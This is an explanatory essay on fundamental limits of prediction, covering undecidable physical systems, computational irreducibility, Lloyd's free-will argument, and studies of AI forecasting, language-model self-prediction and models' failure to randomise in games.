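The theorem guarantees only that some pair of states looks the same to the observer. It does not identify any quantity the observer must be ignorant of, and the difference between the two states may be unimportant. But it does rule out Laplace's starting point, complete knowledge of the present state, because an observer that cannot distinguish all the possible present states cannot always know which one the universe is in.

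Even an observer that studies only itself cannot perfectly observe all of its own properties. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) counts an observation of a property as perfect only if it would be right whatever state the observed system was in. Without this condition, an instrument stuck on "yes" could count as perfect in perhaps half of all cases. Aerts uses a diagonal argument to show that every observer has some definite yes-or-no properties that it cannot observe perfectly in itself, although another observer might be able to.

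### A universe of classical particles

Breuer's theorem does not determine how much an observer can learn about an object outside itself. In August 2026 Gonda and colleagues found that, in their toy universe of classical particles, this depends on two features of the observer.

The first is the observer's record of the interaction, which may be the observer's complete state or only half of its variables, such as the positions of its particles without their momenta.

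The other is its initial information, meaning how narrowly the starting state of its measuring equipment is fixed. That state may be completely open, exactly fixed, or partly fixed, for instance with exact positions and momenta that could have any value.

Gonda and colleagues also distinguish measurements by what the observer is trying to learn. This can be the object's state before the interaction, its state afterwards, or something that a second measurement of the same kind would confirm. They call the last type repeatable.

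| Initial information | Record | State before | State after | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | half of own state | half | nothing | nothing |
| none | complete | everything | nothing | nothing |
| partial | half of own state | half | half | half |
| partial | complete | everything | everything | half |
| complete | half of own state | everything | everything | everything |
| complete | complete | everything | everything | everything |

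The observer can learn at most half of the object's variables, and only in certain combinations. For example, it can learn all the positions or all the momenta, but not both the position and the momentum of the same particle.

An observer without initial information can learn about an object's past by swapping states with it. The observer ends up in the object's old state and so has a complete record of it. But the object now has the observer's old state, about which the observer knows nothing, so a second observer who repeated the swap would get an unrelated result.

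The same observer can predict nothing. In a two-bit example, the object is one bit and the equipment is the other, and all four combinations are possible at the start. A reversible law turns each combination into a different one of the four, so all four are still possible after the interaction. The object can then be in state 0 or state 1 when the record is 0, and the record gives no information about which. Gonda and colleagues point out that this result holds for any reversible dynamics, not just for their toy universe.

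Prediction is harder than reconstructing the past because the information has to be in both the object and the record at the same time. Reconstruction requires only the record, so the interaction may destroy the property in the object. This difference appears only in the first two rows of the table, where the observer has no initial information.

The observer in the fourth row, who has a complete record and partial initial information, can find out the object's exact state before an interaction, or use a different interaction to find out its exact state afterwards. In the second case, the interaction disturbs the object and the record in matching ways, so the observer can read the object's final state from the record but cannot choose it in advance. If the measurement has to be repeatable, however, the same observer can learn at most half of the object's variables. The paper's abstract states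 this limit without mentioning repeatability, but the theorems establish it only for repeatable measurements.

A large enough observer with complete initial information avoids every limit in the table. If it stores data only in the positions of its own particles, it needs two of them for each particle in the object, one to store the position and one to store the momentum. Even then, its record does not specify its own complete state.

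These results apply only to linear dynamics, in which interactions just add positions and momenta together and multiply them by constants. Free particles and ideal springs behave this way, but planets attracting each other and colliding molecules do not. The model also assumes that the observer already knows how the interaction works and which starting states are possible, and it excludes the memory needed to store this knowledge.

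The observer also cannot produce initial information for itself, because no interaction in the model can narrow down the starting state of its equipment. Gonda and colleagues suggest that this information might come from the low entropy, or high degree of order, of the early universe, but they leave the question open. If so, a predictor's ability to foresee anything depends on that early order.

### How exact the data must be

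Even a complete list of particles is of limited use if the numbers on it are slightly wrong. Del Santo (2020), in *Indeterminism, causality and information*, adapts an example from the physicist Max Born. A particle bounces back and forth between two walls a distance l apart. The predictor knows exactly where it starts, but knows its speed only to within Δv. After a time t, the range of possible positions is t·Δv wide, so at

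t = l/Δv

the particle could be anywhere between the walls. If the walls are one metre apart and the speed is uncertain by a billionth of a metre per second, this takes about 32 years. Each further decimal place in the speed makes the forecast last ten times as long.

In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially, so each extra decimal place of precision in the initial measurements extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time. Vastola reports that, for this reason, scientists think nobody could predict the weather more than a few weeks ahead, even with the best possible instruments.

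Some physicists and philosophers doubt that the remaining decimal places exist at all. Del Santo argues that classical physics is deterministic only if every quantity has an exact value with infinitely many digits, and that a finite region cannot contain that much information. Under the Bekenstein bound, a kilogram of matter inside a sphere of radius one metre can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. Del Santo therefore keeps Newton's equations but replaces exact numbers with "finite-information quantities", which leave more than one future open. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, reach a similar conclusion from quantum mechanics. They read Heisenberg's principle as a fact about nature and not just about measurement, which would mean that no particle ever has both an exact position and an exact momentum. If either view is right, a demon has no complete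 state to collect, and the universe is not deterministic. Neither argument is conclusive. Del Santo acknowledges that the two versions of classical physics make the same empirical predictions, and a limit on the information that anyone could store in a region does not show that its particles lack exact positions. Potter and colleagues' reading of quantum mechanics is incompatible with the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, in which every particle has an exact position at all times.

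## Is there a faster way to learn the future than to let it happen?

Sometimes there is. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries before it happens. Other systems have no such shortcut, even for a predictor that knows their exact starting state. For some questions about whether a system will ever do something, no method gives the right answer in every case. If the question covers only a fixed period, a simulation can usually answer it in principle, but it may not finish before the event.

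### A particle that works as a computer

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, described a single particle that bounces between mirrors and can carry out any computation. The particle's position encodes the complete state of a Turing machine, and the mirrors are arranged so that each trip performs one step of the program.

Suppose that the tape holds only 0s and 1s, and that the machine has up to ten internal states, numbered 0 to 9. A point in a square can then record the machine's state and tape in the decimal digits of the point's coordinates, x and y. The first digit of x is the machine's state, the next is the symbol under the head, and the rest are the symbols to the right of the head. The digits of y are the symbols to the left, starting with the nearest.

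For example, let the machine be in state 3 with a 1 under the head, then 0, 1, 1 to the right, and 0, 1 to the left. The point is

x = 0.31011, y = 0.01.

One of the machine's rules might be "in state 3, on reading 1, write 0, switch to state 5 and move right." The head is now over a 0, with 1, 1 to its right and 0, 0, 1 to its left, so the new point is

x = 0.5011, y = 0.001.

The same two formulas produce this move whatever is on the rest of the tape:

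new x = 10(x − 0.31) + 0.5 and new y = y/10.

These operations apply to every point whose x begins with 0.31. They stretch that part of the square tenfold in one direction, squeeze it tenfold in the other and move it. A rule that moves the head left squeezes x and stretches y. The machine has a finite number of rules, so the square divides into a finite number of rectangles, each with its own stretch and shift.

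Moore turns these formulas into a particle's path. The particle flies up through a flat window, crossing it at the point (x, y), and mirrors then guide it around and back up through the window. To stretch or squeeze, Moore uses pairs of parabolic mirrors that share a focus. Parallel paths that hit one mirror cross at the focus and leave the other mirror parallel again, but farther apart or closer together. Each rectangle needs only one set of mirrors, and Moore adds that a smooth force field could replace them.

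If state 9 means that the program has stopped, the program halts exactly when the particle crosses the window at a point where x begins with 9. Predicting whether the particle will ever cross there therefore means solving the halting problem, which is undecidable. No method can give the right answer for every starting point, even if the predictor knows the starting point exactly.

Chaos is a milder obstacle to prediction. Moore compares his system with a simple chaotic one, in which each step shifts the sequence of digits by one place. A longer forecast needs more digits of the starting point, but anyone who has them can skip the intermediate steps, because the first digit after 1,000 steps is the one that started 1,000 places further along. Moore's machine rewrites its digits as it runs, so later digits can't simply be read from the starting point. Nearby paths in his system usually separate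 more slowly than in a chaotic one, because the machine's head moves back and forth, but the system's long-run behaviour is harder to predict.

### Walls finer than a proton

Moore called his systems "somewhat contrived", and *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) says he outlined the landscape of forces "not very precisely". Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, give an explicit construction that needs only a flat table, one ball and fixed walls, although Moore had suspected that two dimensions might be too few.

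The construction stores the Turing machine's tape in a single number by taking digits alternately from the tape's right and left halves, with a separate interval for each position of the head. The ball runs through corridors, one for each rule of the machine. Parabolic walls move the head, and zigzag walls read the symbol by sending the ball one way for 0 and the other for 1. If the program halts, the ball hits a wall at a right angle and retraces its path, so its motion repeats forever. Otherwise, the path never closes. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether the ball's path is periodic.

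Miranda and Ramos also require the ball to pass through every step of the computation and to start at a point whose exact coordinates a Turing machine can write down. Without these requirements, someone could first find out which programs halt, then place the walls so that the ball ends up in the right region. It would be hard to predict where the ball ends up, but only because the answer was built into the table's layout.

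The table is impossible to build. To read a symbol ten cells from the starting position, the zigzag wall needs straight pieces 3⁻³² times as long as the interval that stores the tape. If that interval is one metre wide, each piece is narrower than a proton. Similar systems have the same problem. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), a tape of n cells requires a precision of roughly 2⁻ⁿ.

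### A gap that no algorithm can find

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that a problem physicists already cared about is undecidable. They showed that no algorithm can determine, from the forces between neighbouring particles, whether an infinitely large quantum material has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest energy state. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains that it affects how the material behaves near absolute zero.

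Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, outline the proof in four steps:

1. Choose the forces so that the material's lowest energy state contains the whole run of a Turing machine, as a quantum combination of all its steps.
2. Add an energy cost if the machine halts. For a run of T steps the cost is only about 1/T², which is too small to matter in a large material.
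3. Amplify the cost by making the material run many copies of the computation side by side. A tiling pattern that never repeats makes room for them.
4. Combine this with one system that has a gap and one that does not, so that the total energy cost determines which of them the material resembles.

The material then has a gap if the machine halts and no gap if it runs for ever.

The result concerns a gap rather than a future event, but it blocks a shortcut physicists often use, which is to study small samples and extrapolate. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, point out that a system can appear to have a gap over a wide range of sizes and then lose it at a larger one. Early simulations of the kagome antiferromagnet, a much-studied magnet, indicated a gap, but later ones did not, and whether it has one was still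 an open question in June 2026.

Cubitt, Pérez-García and others extended the proof to a chain of particles in 2020, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia found that this version is extremely fragile. Special marker particles divide the chain into segments, and each segment runs the computation. Each marker raises the chain's energy by almost exactly as much as its segment lowers it. The segment's effect is slightly larger, but the difference shrinks very quickly as segments get longer. If each marker adds slightly more energy, by any amount ε, the increase outweighs that difference in every segment above a certain length. Computations that need longer segments then no longer affect the gap, so a computer can determine whether there is a gap by checking a finite number of chain lengths. It is unclear whether the 2015 material has a similar weakness.

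The ends of a chain can also affect its gap, so Xu and colleagues studied an infinite chain with no ends. The question is still undecidable there, but their algorithm can calculate upper limits on the gap that come as close to the true value as one likes. No algorithm can do the same for lower limits, so no general method can confirm a gap in every chain that has one.

### Fluids that compute

In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas built a Turing machine into the steady flow of a frictionless fluid. A speck drifting in the current crosses the same disc again and again, as Moore's particle crosses its window. According to *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (2025), the move from one crossing to the next can reproduce a step of any Turing machine. No single algorithm can then tell, for every such speck, whether it will eventually reach a given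 region.

Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, extended this to fluids with friction, which obey the Navier–Stokes equations. They chose flows in which the friction term is zero, so the construction works however thick the fluid is. But they have to change the geometry of the curved three-dimensional space the fluid fills, often by a large amount, to suit the flow, so the theorem does not show that water in a tank can compute.

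Terence Tao had hoped that fluid computers would help show that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. If a fluid could compute, one might program it to concentrate its energy until its speed became infinite. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations can break down, which 10,000 AI agents had found, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also relied heavily on AI, proved this for fluids with no outside force acting on them. Their strategy, which Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), does not need a fluid computer. They calculated an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to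 it.

Laplace's demon would also fail if a flow broke down, because the equations would no longer give the flow a smooth future and there might be nothing to calculate. This differs from an undecidable flow, in which the speck has a definite future that no general method can find.

### What changes when there is a deadline

Like the halting problem, the questions about the particle and the speck become answerable once there is a deadline. If Moore's particle makes a million trips in an hour, the head moves at most a million cells, so about a million digits of x and y are enough to predict the particle's position. A computer can also, in principle, calculate the gap of a finite piece of material. Quanta Magazine notes that every object on a laboratory bench has a finite number of molecules and that every measurement has a finite number of decimal places.

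Physicists disagree about how much this matters. Wolpert told the magazine that the results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore thinks it solipsistic to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite, and scientists do use infinite models for finite things, as when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. Both can be right, because the theorems rule out a single formula for the long-run fate of all such systems, which matters to theorists, but don't prevent short-term forecasts.

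Undecidability may also be rare among systems that nobody designed. The logistic map, a simple model of a growing population, repeatedly replaces a number x with ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed growth rate. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) found that the growth rates for which the motion itself can carry out any computation have measure zero. A growth rate picked at random therefore has zero probability of being one of them. This result is more reassuring about populations than about machines, because engineers do not choose their designs at random.

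### Computational irreducibility

Many questions about the future become answerable when they have a deadline, but finding the answer may still take too long. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the fastest way to find their outcome is to run them step by step. His favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule.

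In the automaton called Rule 30, each cell's new colour depends on the old colours of the cell and its two neighbours. If the cell or its right neighbour was black, the cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise it takes the same colour as its left neighbour. Starting from one black cell (1 is black and 0 is white), the first rows are:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
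| 2 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 |

The middle cells are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the sequence continues without any obvious pattern. The straightforward way to find the middle cell of row one million is to compute all the rows before it, which takes up to a trillion cell updates.

Rule 90 is just as simple, but it has a shortcut. A cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. Starting from one black cell in row 0, only every second cell in row t can be black. If these cells are numbered from the left, starting at 0, cell j is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of j lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. Finding the colour of a cell in row one million then requires only comparing two numbers of about 20 binary digits each.

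Even Rule 30 can be computed somewhat faster than one row at a time. Each cell's colour depends on five adjacent cells two rows earlier, so a computer with a 32-entry table can skip every other row. Skipping nine rows out of ten takes a table with about two million entries. Irreducibility therefore has to mean that the work grows about as fast as the number of steps, whatever the method.

In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to basic questions about Rule 30's middle column, including whether it ever settles into a repeating pattern and whether computing its nth cell always takes at least about n steps. In September 2026, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* proved that no column can stay one colour for ever if the automaton starts with finitely many black cells. The paper's acknowledgments describe ruling out other repeating patterns as the natural next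 step. The lack of a known shortcut is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

### How exact does the forecast have to be?

The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi argued in 2022 that computational irreducibility rules out prediction only at the highest standards of precision. A process may have no shortcut to its exact final state and still allow good approximate forecasts.

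In Rule 30, for example, the middle column may be irreducible, but the left edge is easy to predict. Row one million begins with 11001, because from row 2 onwards, every even row begins that way and every odd row begins with 11011. The rule guarantees that the first, second and fifth cells stay black, the third stays white, and the fourth changes colour at every step. One can also predict, without computing a long row, that about half its cells will be black. This is not proved, but it agrees with the rows people have computed.

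The argument convincingly shows that an irreducible process need not be unpredictable in general. But rough questions can also be hard. No method can always determine whether Moore's particle will ever reach the strip, even though the answer is simply yes or no. And if someone wires a lamp to the middle cell of row one million, a forecast that about half the cells will be black doesn't help predict whether the lamp will light.

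### Can you foresee your own decision?

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) modeled people making choices as Turing machines he called "deciders". Running a decider for T steps shows whether it answers yes or no by then. Lloyd argued that no general method can always find this out faster.

His argument uses the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. According to the theorem, a computer with sufficiently more time can solve problems that it otherwise could not. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input. The proof adds a deadline to the halting argument:

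1. Suppose that a program F always correctly predicts what any decider will answer within T steps, and that F itself always finishes slightly before T.
2. Build a decider D. Given the text of any decider, D uses F to predict how that decider will respond to its own text, then gives the opposite answer. If F predicts no answer, D says yes.
3. Reversing an answer takes only a few steps, so D still answers within T.
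4. Give D its own text. F predicts D's answer, and D gives a different one.

F is therefore wrong about D. *Free Agency and Determinism* quotes Lloyd's conclusion that any general method must take longer than T for some decisions. Lloyd infers that even if a person's brain is completely deterministic, she cannot, in general, know what she will decide without going through a process at least as involved as the decision itself. He thinks this explains why people feel that they have free will.

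The theorem guarantees only that a method will be too slow for some deciders, such as D, which is designed to contradict the method's prediction. It does not show that a particular person's next choice is one of the hard cases. A voter who has supported the same party for forty years can foresee her next vote without weighing up the candidates. Lloyd's explanation of the feeling of freedom is also more speculative than his theorem, since people may feel free even when they make choices they could easily have foreseen.

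The time hierarchy theorem gives irreducibility a firmer basis in at least one case. Matthew Cook proved that a cellular automaton called Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that he did this by showing that Rule 110 can run cyclic tag systems, a simple kind of list-processing machine, and that one such system can run any program. Later researchers made the imitation efficient. So not every pattern in Rule 110 can have a shortcut as good as Rule 90's. If every pattern did, a computer could finish any 2ⁿ-step computation in a number of steps that grew only as a fixed power of n, which the theorem rules out.

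That still allows smaller shortcuts. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and claims that finding a cell in row N of Rule 110 requires simulating every step in order. But the usual argument for this assumes that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently can't be solved dramatically faster by splitting the work among many processors. Even then, the argument rules out only very large speedups from parallel computing, not every way of skipping steps.

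### An hour in 3.6 seconds

Lloyd's limit concerns the number of computational steps rather than the time they take, so a faster machine can still predict an outcome before it happens. A computer that runs a target's dynamics a thousand times faster than the target itself can predict an hour of its behaviour in 3.6 seconds. This works even if the target is completely irreducible, because the computer needs no shortcut. It does need the right starting data, and the target must not respond to the forecast. Weather centres use the same speed advantage every day, with simplified models of the atmosphere.

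This advantage disappears if the target is a whole universe that includes the computer. Suppose the computer can perform b operations a second, and that simulating one second of everything outside it takes r operations. To simulate the whole universe step by step, the computer must also simulate its own b operations, and each of these takes at least one operation. One second of the universe therefore takes at least

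(b + r)/b = 1 + r/b

seconds to simulate. This is always more than one second, however large b is, because a faster computer also has more of its own work to simulate.

Suppose the computer is so powerful that simulating the rest of the universe takes only 1 operation for every 99 the computer can perform. If it starts at noon and tries to calculate the complete state of the universe at one o'clock, including its own, it will finish about 36 seconds after one.

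This calculation assumes that the computer takes no shortcuts. It could save time by summarizing its own work, for example as "the computer will still be running at one o'clock", but then it would no longer predict the complete state. Wolpert's 2001 theorem shows that even with shortcuts, no computer can be guaranteed to predict the future before it happens.

If the same computer simulates everything in the universe except itself, it finishes about 36 seconds after noon. It can then predict what everything else will do almost an hour in advance, provided that its own activity either doesn't affect the rest or has an effect simple enough to estimate without simulating itself.

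## Do these limits show up in real AI systems, and what do people conclude about superintelligence?

Most of what AI systems forecast today does not react to the forecast, so the theorems do not apply. AI systems that have to predict themselves or each other often fail, but usually for more ordinary reasons than those in the proofs. The best-known arguments about how far ahead a superintelligence could predict also rest mainly on noise, missing data and limited computing.

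### Hurricanes

Predicting a hurricane's path does not change it. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and one from Google DeepMind is now among its best guides to a storm's path and strength. DeepMind's model learns patterns from large data sets, while older "dynamical" models solve the equations for air and heat on a supercomputer. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a DeepMind paper published in *Nature* in August 2026 found that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

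Hurricane Isaias, which reached Florida in October 2026, was a good test of AI forecasting. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted the storm would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly placed the landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

The remaining errors come from problems with models and data, and improving both should reduce them until chaos sets a limit. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told eNCA's news agency that individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's track or strength from one run to the next, so human specialists decide which models to trust and blend them. He added that an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure.

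### Elections, prices and wars

Forecasts about human affairs are a harder case, because people sometimes read them. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 · ln(p_bots / p_pros),

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A score of 0 is a draw. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season. The last column converts it into a ratio.

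| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked everyone individually, human professionals took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the summer result doesn't describe AI forecasters in general.

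A second comparison, ForecastBench, also suggests that AI systems and top human forecasters perform about equally well, but its evidence is weaker. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and computers generate the other half from data such as economic statistics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

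The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that hasn't been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

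*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies another problem with the benchmark, which gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system can do well by repeating it. Always answering 50% earns about 50 points, while copying the price would earn 70.93, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

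Nobody has worked out how much of the remaining error comes from poor reasoning, how much from missing information, and how much from events that no available evidence could settle. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of certainty, so there was little room to improve on those prices.

A few forecasts do affect what they predict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi. He did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people's AIs were competing for the rest. Each bet moves the price towards the bettor's forecast, which leaves less profit for later bets on the same forecast.

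The same blogger asked two AI forecasters whether the United States and China would agree on a verified treaty to slow down AI, and the forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He belongs to a movement that is spending heavily to bring such a treaty about, and he decided not to give up. If the movement's donors had believed the forecasts and stopped giving, the forecasts themselves would have made a treaty less likely.

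### Can a language model predict its own answers?

Wolpert's first theorem concerns a predictor's own answer, so experiments in which AI systems predict themselves come closer to the situation it describes. These systems are language models, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether one such model can learn something about its own behaviour that another model could not learn by studying the first.

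In a typical question, the researchers asked the model to name the second character of the response it would give if it had to complete the words "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers checked the answer by giving the model the original words in a separate conversation.

Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on sets of prompts left out of the training.

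| Model to predict | Its accuracy about itself | The other model's accuracy about it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The percentages are low partly because many of the questions have more than two possible answers. Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, so one model being more capable cannot fully explain the gap. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000.

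In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by internally working out the word it would write, then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review, or the length of a response. Writing a review takes many steps of computation, but the model has to produce its prediction straight away.

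Lloyd argues that foreseeing a decision takes at least as much work as making it, but this does not show that such failures are unavoidable. A model that chose a character's name before it began to write could report the name immediately.

The advantage also disappeared on some questions with short answers. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

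Later studies have found more cases like this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. The training helped, but each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. In the tasks that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple statistical method that used only the input text matched the models' reports about themselves, so a correct report was no evidence that a model had introspected. The paper accepts, however, that a model simulating itself would have information that nobody could get from the prompt alone.

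Another objection concerns the comparison between models. In 2025 Song and colleagues checked whether language models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, match the probabilities they assign to sentences. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested 21 models and attributed the matches to similarity between models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains their view that models are best at predicting the models most like them, and each model is most like itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) criticises the imitators in the 2024 experiments because they learned from a limited set of examples. It instead compares a model's predictions with the behaviour of other models, which it describes as a stronger test.

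*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, which is fair, although results often differ because the studies set different tasks. The advantage found in 2024 is real for very short outputs, but it came from models that are now two years old, and there is little evidence that it extends to behaviour anyone would need to predict. Similarity may explain the advantage, but it would still be an advantage.

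A much better way to predict a language model is to run a copy of it on the same prompt. If the settings remove all randomness, the copy gives the same answer, however long. The copy works as an external predictor as long as nobody shows its output to the original.

None of the errors in these experiments follows from Wolpert's theorem, because the questions were about a separate conversation in which the model never saw its prediction. For the theorem to apply, someone would have to ask a model, "Will your answer to this question be no?"

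### Outguessing an opponent

In matching pennies, two perfect predictors can do no better than choose at random. Language models tend to do worse because they are too predictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on a version of the game with unequal prizes. Anyone can download three of the models, and the other three are from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each cell gives Row's prize first and Column's second, as multiples of a base sum.

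| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column's expected payoff is p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. If these differed, Column would always choose the better one and Row could exploit that, so in equilibrium they are equal and p = ½. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's expected payoff is kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k.

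Raising Row's prize for Top should therefore make Column play Left less often, without changing how often Row plays Top. But all six models played Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when k was 8 and they could reason before choosing. People made the same mistake in an earlier experiment, where 96% chose Top.

An opponent who expects such a player to choose Top will nearly always be correct, and can respond by playing Right. Row then gets 1 instead of its expected 1.875 in equilibrium, and Column gets 2 instead of 1.5.

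Foster read a sample of the models' replies. In many of them, the model calculated the correct probabilities and then argued for a single choice. One reply from Google's Gemma 4 described its equilibrium strategy as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

The models also had trouble choosing at random in a separate task without an opponent. Foster told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third, and the other letter the rest of the time. After reasoning about it, most chose the more likely letter every time. When he showed them their earlier choices, several began to alternate. When he asked for an even split, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each letter. Fair coin flips would produce that result in about 12 of the 48.

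A tool that supplies random numbers solved most of this second problem. With it, the models' choices came within about one to three percentage points of the stated probabilities, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. In the game, however, the tool was optional, and Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of its decisions when k was 4 or 8.

Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by using half of each model's saved replies to find the best response and the other half to test it. With the tool available, the opponent earned about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool most of the time, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. No live opponent took part, so we don't know whether one that learned as it played would find these weaknesses.

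Most of these models lose because they do not randomise when they should, which has little to do with the second demon theorem. Foster adds that an opponent who has studied one copy of a model may be able to exploit every other copy. Copies do not automatically benefit from being alike, though. The models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict themselves did not clearly improve at coordinating with themselves.

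### A photon that contradicts the forecast

Among the recent papers on real machines, only *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* tries to build the contradiction itself. It describes a procedure that takes any predictor with a fixed deadline and produces an experiment whose result the predictor must get wrong. The experiment needs only moderately more computing than the predictor does, so its size is no obstacle in principle.

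The simplest version uses a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, a device that splits the path of a single photon in two and rejoins the two paths in front of two detectors. The photon reaches detector 0 with probability cos²(φ/2) and detector 1 with probability sin²(φ/2), where φ is an adjustable phase. It therefore always reaches detector 0 when φ = 0 and detector 1 when φ = π.

1. The controller gives the predictor a complete description of the experiment that is now running, including the controller's own program.
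2. The predictor forecasts which detector will click.
3. If the forecast is detector 0, the controller sets φ to π. If the forecast is detector 1, it sets φ to 0.
4. The photon arrives, and the other detector clicks.

The controller has to finish before the photon reaches the place where the phase acts. If the controller took a millionth of a second, the photon would have to travel through about 200 metres of optical fibre in the meantime.

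A predictor that randomises does no better, because the experiment runs the predictor and reads its actual forecast. The randomising weather forecaster, by contrast, could keep each day's random draw secret until the weather was settled.

The theorem and the procedure are mathematics, and the interferometer is a proposal that the paper does not report testing. There would be little doubt about the result if someone built it, because Ismael's box with two lights already does the same thing without quantum equipment.

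The paper's more useful contribution is a rule for engineers. It calls a controller "Gödel-safe" if nothing computed from the description of the current run can affect the result of that run. The controller may still react to its sensors and analyse its own program for use in later runs. The rule prevents the contradiction but does not make any predictor accurate.

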